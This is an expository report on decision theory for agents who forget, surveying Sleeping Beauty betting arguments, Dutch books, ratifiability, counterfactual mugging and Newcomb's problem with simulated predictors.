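In some games, every ratifiable policy has irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full, so the results concern approximations. Under a mild condition on how rarely observations occur, Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a very precise approximation is complete for a class called CLS ("continuous local search"), meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. These problems always have a solution, which can be found by repeatedly improving a candidate, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for them. Tewolde and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that a fast method exists when a larger error is allowed.

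Finding the best policy is harder. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given ex ante value is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast general method. One proof in the 2023 paper turns a logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". In the game, chance picks one condition, and the player has to say whether each of its three variables is true. She sees only the variable in question, not the condition it came from or her earlier answers. She wins 1 if her answers satisfy the condition. A policy with a value of 1 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is a standard NP-hard problem. By contrast, an agent who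 never forgets can find its best policy quickly.

Deciding whether any *ratifiable* policy reaches a given value is also NP-hard. This follows from the theorem because the best policy is itself ratifiable. So although a causal thirder can quickly check whether a policy is ratifiable by comparing acts one at a time, they have no comparably quick way to check whether it is the best.

Ratifiability has a further advantage when there are several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) add a policeman to the absent-minded driver problem. The policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the motorway, and a camera guards the second exit. The driver wins 1 if he avoids both the policeman and the camera. This game has no ordinary equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing their whole strategy. It does have an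 equilibrium if the driver can change only one choice at a time, and they prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. In this game's equilibrium, the driver continues with probability (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 1/√5, about 0.45. The driver then wins with probability 0.38. He would win with probability 0.45 if he continued at both junctions, but he can't achieve this by changing only one choice (own calculation).

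Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding such equilibria approximately is PPAD-complete, which makes it about as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium in a game without forgetting. Deciding whether an evidential equilibrium exists is harder. They also proved that their hardness results hold even in games without chance events, because random choices that a player makes and then forgets can replace those events.

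## How halfers answer, and what good bets show about credences

Halfers can accept every calculation in the last two sections and still keep a credence of 1/2 in Heads. The sure losses in additive games came from combining that credence with causal decision theory, so a halfer can change how Beauty decides instead of what she believes. A halfer can also deny that good bets are evidence of correct credences.

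### Halfing with evidential decision theory

Briggs pairs thirding with causal decision theory and halfing with evidential decision theory, so on this view we must settle how Beauty should choose before we can settle what she should believe.

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty the same bet at every awakening. For each history H, let P(H) be its prior probability, n(H) the number of awakenings in it, and X(H) what the bet wins or loses each time she takes it. Briggs says that she bets at *thirder odds* if she accepts the bet exactly when

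Σ P(H) × n(H) × X(H) > 0.

Causal thirders and evidential halfers agree here, as they did about the 60-cent ticket. A causal thirder gets the factor n(H) from her credence in H, while an evidential halfer gets it by counting the bet at every awakening. How the halfer divides P(H) among those awakenings again makes no difference.

Briggs proves that causal thirders are immune to Dutch books, and the proof applies to everyone who bets at thirder odds. An evidential halfer bets at those odds, so she avoids Hitchcock's Dutch book. She values his waking bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 dollars and refuses it. Briggs credits Frank Arntzenius with pointing out in 2002 that a halfer would accept such a bet only if she were also a causal decision theorist.

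An evidential thirder counts the Tails awakenings twice, in both her credence and the payoff. Conitzer shows the effect by raising Left's payoff after Heads from 3 to 5 dollars in the Left/Right game. With a fair coin, always pressing Left is now worth 2.50 dollars and always pressing Right is still worth 2. But an evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 dollars and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 2.67, so she presses Right.

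Other payoffs for Left show how far each combination is from the best plan (own calculation).

| How Beauty decides | She presses Left if it pays more than |
|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $2 |
| Causal thirder | $4 |
| Evidential halfer | $4 |
| Evidential thirder | $8 |
| Best plan on Sunday | $4 |

Briggs also gives a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 dollars on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. At each awakening, she takes a bet that loses 20 dollars on Heads and wins 5 on Tails. She loses 5 dollars overall either way. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she accepts it for a few extra cents. A causal thirder values it at −3.33 dollars and refuses.

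### Is causal decision theory the wrong theory for Beauty?

Briggs's pairing favours halfing only if there is a reason to prefer evidential decision theory. Zhang tries to give such a reason by raising three objections to using causal decision theory in Beauty's situation.

One objection is that causal decision theory is normally applied, according to Zhang, when the relevant factors are already in the past, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. If today is Monday, Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice, and both halfers and thirders think today is more likely to be Monday than Tuesday. But causal decision theory requires only that today's act can't influence the other choice, and many future events are beyond an agent's control.

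Zhang also denies that Hitchcock's Dutch book forces a loss on a causal halfer. If the halfer expects to accept the waking bet at the other awakening, she values accepting now at about −5 dollars and refusing at slightly less. Zhang thinks a rational person would avoid a situation where both options are bad by refusing to take part in the experiment or asking the researchers to stop it. This adds an option that the original problem doesn't contain, though it may be good advice. It also implies that a causal halfer needs protection from her own later choices, whereas a causal thirder can stay in the experiment and turn the bet down.

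In the remaining objection, Beauty wakes 100 times after Tails. She is then more likely to choose differently on different days, which Zhang thinks should suit causal decision theory better. Yet a causal halfer still accepts Hitchcock's bet each time, and she loses more the more often she accepts. An evidential halfer refuses the bet however often she wakes, but so does a causal thirder, whose credence in Heads is only 1/101. The growing loss counts against combining causal decision theory with halfing, but doesn't show which of the two to give up.

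If the coin is tossed early, Zhang's Beauty has credence 2/3 in Heads after hearing "Monday", which exposes her to Draper and Pust's Dutch book under either decision theory. Changing the decision theory therefore protects a double halfer from the books described so far, but leaves a Lewisian halfer exposed to this one.

### Different rooms, the same decision

The defence of evidential halfing has so far assumed that Beauty makes the same observation every time she bets. Conitzer removes this assumption with a three-sided coin that lands Heads, Tails or Edge, each with probability 1/3. Suppose Beauty wakes once in a red room after Heads, once in a blue room after Tails, and once in each room after Edge (this report adds the colours). Choosing Left pays 3 dollars after Heads or Tails and nothing after Edge. Choosing Right pays 2 dollars at each awakening after Edge and nothing otherwise.

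Always pressing Left is worth 2/3 × $3 = $2, and always pressing Right is worth 1/3 × $4 = $1.33. Suppose she wakes in the red room, which rules out Tails. Thirders and double halfers both give Heads and Edge a credence of 1/2 each, because each of these histories contains one red room.

A causal decision theorist values Left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and Right at 1/2 × $2 = $1, so she presses Left. An evidential decision theorist notices that the two rooms present her with the same problem. If she presses Right here, she very probably presses Right in the blue room too, so she values Right at 1/2 × $4 = $2. She therefore presses Right in both rooms and does worse than she could have.

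A Lewisian halfer seems to escape this argument because they split the probability of Edge between two awakenings, which makes their credence in Heads 2/3 in the red room. With that credence, even an evidential decision theorist prefers Left, which has an expected payoff of 2 dollars against 1.33 for the other option (own calculation). Conitzer rules this out by adding one awakening after Heads and one after Tails, both in a third kind of room where Beauty has nothing to decide. Beauty then wakes twice however the coin lands, and all three rules give a credence of 1/2.

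The game is additive, so evidential halfers lack the causal thirder's guarantee of making the best choices in additive games. Conitzer turns the same idea into a Dutch book. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The researchers offer her one bet on Sunday and another whenever she is in a white or black room.

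| Bet | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| White or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so everyone accepts it. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, three histories remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each has two awakenings, exactly one of them in a white room. Halfers and thirders therefore both assign credence 1/3 to each history and 2/3 to "opposite".

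A causal decision theorist values the bet in the white room at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist expects to make the same choice in a black room as in a white one, so she values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts in both colours and loses 2 for certain.

Conitzer traces the mistake to the history in which Beauty wakes in a black room and then a grey one. Accepting in a black room would lose 24 in that history, but being in a white room rules it out. So when Beauty is in a white room, she counts her acceptance in a black room only in histories where it wins. The evidential halfer multiplies payoffs and divides credence, and these cancel only if the awakenings that give evidence about one another are the same as those she can't tell apart. Conitzer points out that Briggs's proof implicitly assumes they are the same.

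### Can evidence stop at the door?

An evidential decision theorist could avoid the Dutch book by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black room. Conitzer finds this implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we become more confident that she is kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference. Beauty could know of such a difference if a brain scan had shown that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white and black rooms. But the scan could equally have shown that colour plays no part in her decisions, and one such case is enough for the Dutch book to work.

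The evidence doesn't have to be strong. Let d be how much accepting in a white room raises her probability of accepting in a black one. Accepting rather than refusing is then worth

2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 1/3 × 24 = 6d − 2.

She accepts if d is above 1/3 (own calculation). Perfect correlation gives the 4 in Conitzer's example, but a moderate tendency to treat the two rooms alike would be enough for her to accept.

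The sure loss doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces the white-room and black-room awakenings with two psychological twins who bet from a joint account and can't communicate. Each twin reasons that the other will do the same, and together they suffer the same sure loss. Conitzer grants that a sure loss for two people is less clearly a sign of irrationality than one for a single person. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also do worse than they could, but unlike these twins, they don't share an aim.

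This Dutch book undermines the idea that a halfer is safe once they adopt evidential decision theory, but it doesn't count against halfing itself, because thirders have the same credences here. Conitzer suggests that evidential decision theorists might adopt a narrower version that applies only when an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a predictor's decision. That version wouldn't let a halfer count the other awakening after Tails, which was the reason for adopting the theory.

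### Which awakenings can Beauty coordinate?

Conitzer's examples make causal decision theory look safer than evidential decision theory, but it can also lose money where evidential decision theory does not. The contract described earlier costs Beauty 1 dollar if she signs on both days, 3 dollars if she signs on only one, and nothing if she never signs. A causal decision theorist who expects to sign at the other awakening signs at this one too. An evidential decision theorist considers changing both answers together, so she refuses.

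Suppose she sees red paper on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday (own example). An evidential decision theorist who treats the colours as separate has the same problem. If she expects to sign on blue, signing on red costs her 1 dollar and refusing costs her 3. She can coordinate only awakenings that look the same, and a causal decision theorist can't coordinate even those. Someone who chooses a complete policy on Sunday can coordinate both kinds, and plans never to sign.

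If she instead takes her answer on red as evidence about her answer on blue, she refuses the contract under both colours. Reasoning this way cost her money in the white room, but it does no harm here because seeing red doesn't rule out any history, while seeing the white room does. If she valued "accept in both white and black rooms" with Sunday's probabilities, she would get 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and refuse.

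So the safest way to coordinate is to evaluate whole policies from Beauty's perspective on Sunday. A halfer can recommend this, but Beauty's choices then no longer depend on her waking credences, so good results can't be a reason to prefer a credence of 1/2 to one of 1/3.

### When betting odds and credences differ

Some halfers see this as the natural conclusion. Diachronic Dutch book arguments rely on the assumption that the odds at which Beauty would bet reveal what she believes. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* mentions a reply by Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb (2006) that the argument may fail because credences and betting odds can differ in cases like hers.

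In some simple cases, the odds you should accept don't match your credences. The post mentions someone who is asked to bet that they won't bet today, so that accepting changes the probability of winning, and someone who thinks they will go to hell for betting. In a case closer to Beauty's (own example), you are awakened once and can bet 10 dollars on Heads at even odds, but a careless clerk will process your bet twice if the coin lands Tails. The bet's expected value is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 dollars, so you should refuse it. To break even, you would need to win 20 dollars on Heads. Those odds would normally match a credence in Heads of 1/3, even though yours is 1/2.

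A halfer can reply that Beauty is like the clerk's customer, because Tails doubles her bet without changing her credence. The comparison holds on Sunday, when one plan leads to two bets, and it holds on waking if she is an evidential decision theorist. It fails on waking if she is a causal decision theorist, because the customer's one signature causes both losses, while Beauty's acceptance now causes only one. Briggs accordingly finds that the gap between credences and betting odds arises under evidential decision theory. The post also rejects the reply, and its causal halfer bets according to her credence and accepts the resulting loss.

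So separating bets from credences doesn't give a causal halfer a better way to bet. For that, they would need a reason to count the other awakening after Tails even though their decision can't affect it.

### Armstrong's decisions without waking credences

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, finds that reason in what Beauty cares about. (*Anthropic* reasoning takes account of the reasoner's own existence or location.) Armstrong asks how much she should pay, at each awakening, for a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed Tails, rather than how confident she should be in Heads on waking.

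Suppose she would devote any winnings to a single cause. On Sunday, she calculates that a policy of buying at price x is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she wants to buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. Now suppose she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as different people and cares about their average gain. Two purchases after Tails then produce an average gain of 1 − x. The policy is worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x, and she buys only below 50 pence.

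Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for Heads, but one gives a price like a thirder's and the other a price like a halfer's, because the two Beauties value the outcomes after Tails differently. To have Beauty follow the Sunday plan, Armstrong assumes that agents can commit themselves to later decisions, as long as their later selves remember the commitment and have the same preferences.

| What Beauty values | Highest price for the coupon |
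|---|---|
| A cause that receives all her winnings | £2/3 |
| Everyone's total wellbeing | £2/3 |
| The average wellbeing of her awakened selves | £1/2 |
| Only herself, defined by physical continuity | £2/3 |
| Only herself, defined by psychological continuity | £1/2 |

The average depends on how many other people she cares about. If she also cares about w other people, the highest price becomes 2(1 + w)/(4 + 3w) pounds. This is 50 pence when w is 0, about 57 pence when w is 1 and about 65 pence when w is 10 (own calculation from Armstrong's formula). Armstrong compares this with a known problem for some halfers, who hold that an observer should reason as if randomly selected from a "reference class" of observers. Their answer can change with the size of the class.

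The prices for selfish agents require a more controversial principle, that agents should decide the same way in two situations if the possible joint decisions and everyone's payoffs are the same in both. Armstrong concedes that causal decision theorists could object that this builds in evidential reasoning, but he replies that even they would want others, including their own future selves, to follow the principle.

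Armstrong's full theory also covers agents who aren't identical. A *linking* is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". It is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by acting as they would when they both believe it. An agent who follows the theory looks for such linkings, accepts them, and maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

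Suppose each agent has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5 pence. At a price of 60 pence, both would buy if they believed they would decide alike, so the linking is self-confirming. At 68 pence, an agent who liked the colour would value buying at 1 − 1.02 + 0.05 = 0.03 pounds, while one who didn't would value it at −0.02 pounds (own calculation). If only one agent liked the colour, only that agent would buy, and the linking would be false.

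This proposal gives halfers only limited help. Most versions of the problem assume that Beauty keeps the money from both awakenings and wants as much as possible, which makes 2/3 the right price for a bet on Tails. A halfer can now explain that price without giving Tails a credence of 2/3, but so can someone who has no view about her credence. Armstrong takes this as a reason to think that probability is the wrong tool for such situations. He says the Dutch books of Hitchcock and Briggs contain hidden assumptions about how much Beauty's different selves value one another.

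It still seems to make sense to ask how confident Beauty is that the coin landed Heads, even if nobody offers her a coupon. Neither Elga's argument nor Titelbaum's comparison of Sunday and Monday night involves payoffs. Armstrong shows that Beauty can decide without answering the question, but not that the question has no answer.

### A Beauty who wants her wealth to grow

The usual betting arguments also assume that Beauty maximises her expected winnings. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) thinks this is a mistake when she makes a series of bets and stakes part of her wealth on each. He uses a coin game from Peters and Gell-Mann that raises the player's wealth by 50 percent on Heads and lowers it by 40 percent on Tails. The expected gain is 5 percent per toss. But one Heads and one Tails multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who keeps staking all their money will probably lose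 almost all of it.

Beauty faces the same danger if she can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds on Sunday and at each awakening. She maximises her expected wealth by staking everything on Tails every time. This leaves her with eight times her starting wealth after Tails and nothing after Heads, so her expected wealth is four times what she started with. Abramowitz's Beauty instead follows the Kelly criterion, so she stakes nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on Tails at each awakening.

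Abramowitz shows that she reaches this stake from either point of view. If she decides on waking, with credence 1/3 in Heads, she chooses the stake b that maximises

1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b).

This is 2/3 of the expected logarithm she would maximise when planning on Sunday, so the best stake is the same. Abramowitz presents this as agreement between Sunday's plan and a thirder's choice. But an evidential halfer would also make Sunday's calculation on waking, since they count the bet twice after Tails (own observation). So we can't tell from a stake of a third whether Beauty is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer.

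A halfer who judges each bet separately can still lose money however the coin lands. In Abramowitz's example, the Sunday bet doubles her wealth on Tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on Heads. Each waking bet raises her wealth by half on Heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on Tails. She expects each bet to make her wealth grow, but together they leave her with slightly less than she started with after Heads, and with about 8/9 of it after Tails.

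Abramowitz also objects to Hitchcock's book because someone who repeatedly makes fair bets of a fixed size will eventually go bankrupt. This matters less if the stakes are small. Wanting her money to grow changes the size of the bets a halfer will accept, but it doesn't protect her from a sure loss. If she has 10,000 dollars, she would need only about half a cent extra to accept Hitchcock's 10-dollar waking bet, and about 1.1 cents extra for the 15-dollar Sunday bet. With 2 cents added to each possible result, she accepts both and still loses more than 4.90 dollars however the coin lands (own calculation).

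### Wrong credences that earn more

Even if we fix Beauty's decision theory and what she wants, good results may not show that her credences are correct. Conitzer shows this with *Three Awakenings with a Coin Toss*. The coin lands Heads 99 percent of the time, and Beauty wakes three times either way. After Heads, she plays the original Three Awakenings game, which pays $200, $300, $0 or $100 for pressing Right zero, one, two or three times, respectively. After Tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left.

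Beauty wakes three times whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so thirders and halfers agree on a credence of 0.99 in Heads. Suppose Beauty is a causal decision theorist who is certain that her other two presses match. Pressing Right gains her 100 dollars after Heads and loses her 100 after Tails, so her expected gain is 98 dollars. She therefore presses Right every time, and this policy has an ex ante value of 0.99 × 100 = 99 dollars.

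Suppose her credences are inexplicably reversed, so that she is 99 percent sure of Tails. She presses Left every time, which is worth 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = 201 dollars (own calculation of both values). Her belief about the coin is absurd, but it earns her more than twice as much as her original credences. Conitzer contrasts this with a gambler who wrongly thinks that red comes up two-thirds of the time at roulette and happens to win. The gambler's win is luck in a single spin, but the reversed credences improve Beauty's *expected* result, which seems a much better test of a belief.

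The example relies on her certainty that her other presses match. If she can randomise, pressing Right with a probability of about 0.145 is ratifiable with the correct credences, and it is worth about 221 dollars (own calculation). She can therefore do well with correct credences. But always pressing Right is ratifiable too, so a Beauty with correct credences can still earn less than one with reversed credences.

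This cannot happen in an additive game, where the causal thirder always does best. If the coin is fair, a causal decision theorist who wants the most money from these games needs a credence of exactly 2/3 in Tails on waking. With a lower credence, she will refuse some ticket that she should buy, and with a higher one, she will pay too much for some ticket (own inference). This is the best evidence for thirding that betting provides, but it depends on judging credences by their ex ante results. Conitzer allows that, once awake, Beauty might care only about doing what is best by her present beliefs. He expects committed halfers to accept a mismatch with Sunday's plan rather than give up their other philosophical commitments.

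### A Beauty who wants chocolate now

Conitzer looks for a case in which Beauty's choice would have to reflect her belief, and proposes a *myopic* Beauty, who is rational but cares only about the very near future. The researchers reward her immediately with chocolate. If they always woke her on both days and gave her chocolate only on Tuesday, she would hope on waking that today was Tuesday. In an additive game, she has no reason to think about her other awakenings, either as effects of her present act or as things it is evidence for.

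Suppose she plays the Left/Right game with a fair coin for chocolate, winning 3 pieces for pressing Left after Heads and 2 for pressing Right after Tails (own example). A halfer presses Left, expecting 1.5 pieces rather than 1, and a thirder presses Right, expecting 1.33 rather than 1. Their choices now differ only because their credences do. It is much harder to say which has chosen well, because neither wants to maximise the total for the whole experiment.

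Over 1,000 runs, always pressing Right would produce about 2,000 pieces and always pressing Left about 1,500. A thirder can divide both totals by the 1,500 awakenings and conclude that Right gives more chocolate per awakening. A halfer can instead average over the awakenings within each run and then across runs, which gives 1.5 pieces for Left and 1 for Right. The same disagreement about how to count awakenings arose when Schwarz measured the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs. Armstrong's selfish agents would likewise pay either 1/2 or 2/3 of a pound, depending on how they defined themselves.

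Conitzer acknowledges that such extreme assumptions make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn more from Beauty's choices than from the original question about her beliefs. With looser assumptions, her choices also reflect how well she coordinates with herself. He thinks the best we can do may be to find cases between these extremes that, taken together, gradually favor one answer.

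## When a predictor's simulation may share the observation

When Beauty hears "Tuesday", the coin's bias stops mattering to her choice, because only Tails leads to a Tuesday awakening. In *counterfactual mugging*, a request for money seems to make the bias irrelevant in the same way. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands Tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands Heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after Tails. The agent knows these rules, and the predictor has just announced Tails and asked for the money.

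Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in a blog post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. In his version, the agent first hears of the game after the coin toss. If it had known before the toss, it could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it refused to pay. The contract would have given it a reason to pay and so made it eligible for the prize.

### A request that comes only after Tails

Suppose the agent can receive this request only if the coin really landed Tails. Then only one state matches its observation, and every rule for self-locating credences assigns it credence 1. Paying loses 100 dollars and causes no benefit, so a causal decision theorist refuses for every prior h below 1.

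An evidential decision theorist also refuses, since the agent already knows it hasn't won the prize and paying is no evidence that it has. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdict for both theories and contrasts them with *updateless decision theory*, which recommends paying because the decision can influence both the Heads and Tails branches.

Before the toss, the agent would have preferred to be someone who pays (own calculation). A policy of paying earns 10,000 dollars after Heads and loses 100 after Tails, so its ex ante value is

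10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100.

This expected value is positive if h > 1/101. With a fair coin it is 4,950 dollars, and the causal decision theorist gives up all of it by refusing. Thirding can't help, because the agent's policy earns the prize in a history where the agent never acts.

### A simulated request after Heads

Suppose the predictor uses a simulation. If the coin lands Heads, the predictor runs a detailed copy of the agent's mind, shows the copy the same request, and checks whether it pays. The copy also hears, falsely, that the coin landed Tails. The agent therefore perceives the same things in two states and can no longer conclude from the announcement that the coin landed Tails.

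| State | Prior probability of its history | Effect of paying, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, simulated | h | +10,000 |
| Tails, real | 1 − h | −100 |

Each history contains exactly one matching state, so thirders and double halfers have credences of h and 1 − h in the two states. In the simulation, paying costs nothing real and causes the predictor to hand over the prize. The causal value of paying, compared with refusing, is therefore

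h × 10,000 − (1 − h) × 100,

which is positive if h > 1/101 (own calculation). Causal decision theory now agrees with the best plan for every coin.

The prior matters again because the observation fits both outcomes and the best act depends on which one occurred. The simulation raises the number of matching Heads states in the earlier threshold formula from 0 to 1. A Lewisian halfer gets the same threshold if those two states are the only ones. But if the real agent is also awake after Heads, waiting to hear about the prize, the halfer splits h between the real agent and the simulation, and the threshold rises to 1/51 (own calculation).

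This result requires the simulation to share everything the agent observes. If the agent notices something that the predictor could not have simulated, it knows that it is real and refuses. The agent must also care about the real agent's money even when it is the simulation, because a simulated agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to win $10,000 for the real one.

Whether running more simulations makes the agent more willing to pay depends on how the predictor uses them (own calculation). Suppose the predictor runs two simulations after Heads, picks one at random and acts on that one's answer. A thirder then counts two simulated states, but paying in each is worth only 5,000 dollars on average, so the threshold is still 1/101.

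If the predictor instead awards the prize only when both simulations pay, a thirder who expects to pay everywhere regards each payment as decisive, so paying looks worthwhile if 2h × 10,000 > (1 − h) × 100, or h > 1/201. For priors between 1/201 and 1/101, always paying is ratifiable even though it loses money on average. Always refusing is also ratifiable, because a single payment wins nothing when the other simulation refuses.

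### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist who is sure of being the real agent takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and two-boxing adds $1,000 either way.

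If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent may be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for an agent with a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars more than two-boxing.

They also consider a predictor that is right only 75 percent of the time and begins by tossing a fair coin. After Heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2 without simulating anyone. After Tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. A one-boxer therefore finds the million with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and a two-boxer with probability 1/4. Always one-boxing has an expected value of 750,000 dollars, and always two-boxing 251,000.

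This problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after Heads and two after Tails. The simulation takes the place of one of the Tails awakenings.

| State | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, real | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1,000 |
| Tails, simulated | 1/3 | 1/4 | +1,000,000 |
| Tails, real | 1/3 | 1/4 | −1,000 |

Weighting the gains by the credences gives the advantage of one-boxing in dollars (own calculation):

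- Thirder: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = 332,667
- Halfer: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = 249,250.

Both take only the opaque box. To find out when they would stop, let the coin land Heads with probability h. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is (1 − h)/(2 − h), and their credence in being real is 1/(2 − h). The denominators cancel, so they one-box if

(1 − h) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means h < 0.999.

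A halfer has credence (1 − h)/2 in being the simulation and (1 + h)/2 in being real. They one-box if

(1 − h) × 1,000,000 > (1 + h) × 1,000, which means h < 999/1001, or about 0.998.

The thirder's threshold is the same as the best plan's because the game is additive. Between the two thresholds, a halfer takes both boxes when one-boxing would be better, and loses up to about 998 dollars a run. The predictor is right with probability 1 − h/2, so thirders one-box if it is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, and halfers if it is right more than about 50.1 percent (own calculation).

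The gap is small, but because of it a halfer's choice can, oddly, depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation that it then ignores. Suppose the predictor always runs the simulation and only then tosses the coin. After Tails it follows the simulation, and after Heads it ignores the simulation and fills the box with probability 1/2. For any policy, the box is as likely to be full as before. But now every history contains one simulated state and one real state, so halfers and thirders both have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. The halfer's threshold moves to 0.999, while the thirder's stays the same (own calculation).

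### Which predictors simulations can imitate

Other predictors, or people who think like the agent, may depend on its policy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues call anything in the environment that depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*. If p is the agent's probability of doing some act, the *dependence function* F(p) is the probability that the dependant does the corresponding act. A perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem has F(p) = p, and the 75 percent predictor has F(p) = 1/4 + p/2.

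A simulation model reproduces F by running a fixed number of simulations, each of which chooses independently according to the agent's policy. The dependant then reacts to their choices, possibly with some randomness of its own. Such a model exists exactly when F equals a polynomial in the acts' probabilities with no negative coefficients, because the probability of any list of simulated choices is a product of the acts' probabilities, and the dependant's reaction to each list has a nonnegative probability.

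Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with Theodora, the prisoner who decides twice under a memory-blocking drug, and her twin Dorothea, who decides once. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Her cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, and Dorothea's own costs Dorothea 2. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

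The negative coefficient in this formula disappears if one also uses 1 − p, the probability of defecting. Dorothea can suppose that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each awakening, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and does the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder has credence 6/7 in being a simulation.

The theorem for exact copies now applies to this model, so the policy with the highest ex ante value is ratifiable. The three ratifiable policies are to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88. Their ex ante values are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 (own calculation), so the last is the best. Cooper and colleagues prove that all simulation models that fit the same dependence function give the same ratifiable policies.

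No number of simulations can produce F(p) = 4p(1 − p). Because F(0) = 0, the dependant must never act when all the simulations decline. But F(1/2) = 1, so the dependant must always act when p = 1/2, even though all the simulations may still decline, however many there are.

One can still approximate any continuous dependence function F. The dependant runs many simulations, records the proportion that do the act, and applies F to it. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. Other ratifiable policies are less informative, because an approximation can stay close to F but have many small wiggles, each of which can add ratifiable policies. With suitably odd approximations, almost any policy can be a limit of ratifiable ones.

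### Generalised generalised thirding

Whether a policy is ratifiable depends only on what small changes to it would do. Cooper and colleagues use this to define credences that don't require a simulation model, under a rule they call *generalised generalised thirding* (GGT). The rule works whenever F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope F′(p) at every policy p.

GGT changes the thirder's formula by multiplying each state's expected count by a weight ρ, which depends on the dependant that acts there:

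P(s) = ρ(s) × E[#(s)] / Σ ρ(s′) × E[#(s′)].

The agent also needs a belief about what its choice would do if it were the dependant. With two acts, let τ(1) be the probability that the dependant does the act if the agent chooses it, and τ(0) the probability if the agent declines. Their definition then gives (own derivation for two acts)

τ(1) = F(p) + (1 − p) × F′(p)/ρ and τ(0) = F(p) − p × F′(p)/ρ.

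The difference between these two probabilities is F′(p)/ρ, so a larger weight ρ makes the agent more confident that it is the dependant but gives its choice less influence if it is the dependant. The weight can be any number large enough to keep both probabilities between 0 and 1.

The slope is 1/2 for the 75 percent predictor. The table shows the result for three weights, with the real agent's weight set to 1 (own calculation).

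| Weight of the prediction | Credence in being the prediction | Effect of one-boxing on the chance of a full box | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $249,500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | $166,333 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/8 | $99,800 |

Each advantage is the ex ante difference of 499,000 dollars divided by the total weight of the real agent and the prediction. The weight therefore changes the agent's credences but can't change its choice. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that if every dependence function is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under causal decision theory with GGT exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value at first order. The best policy always meets this condition. When a simulation model exists, GGT can reproduce the model's credences by using the number of simulations as the weight.

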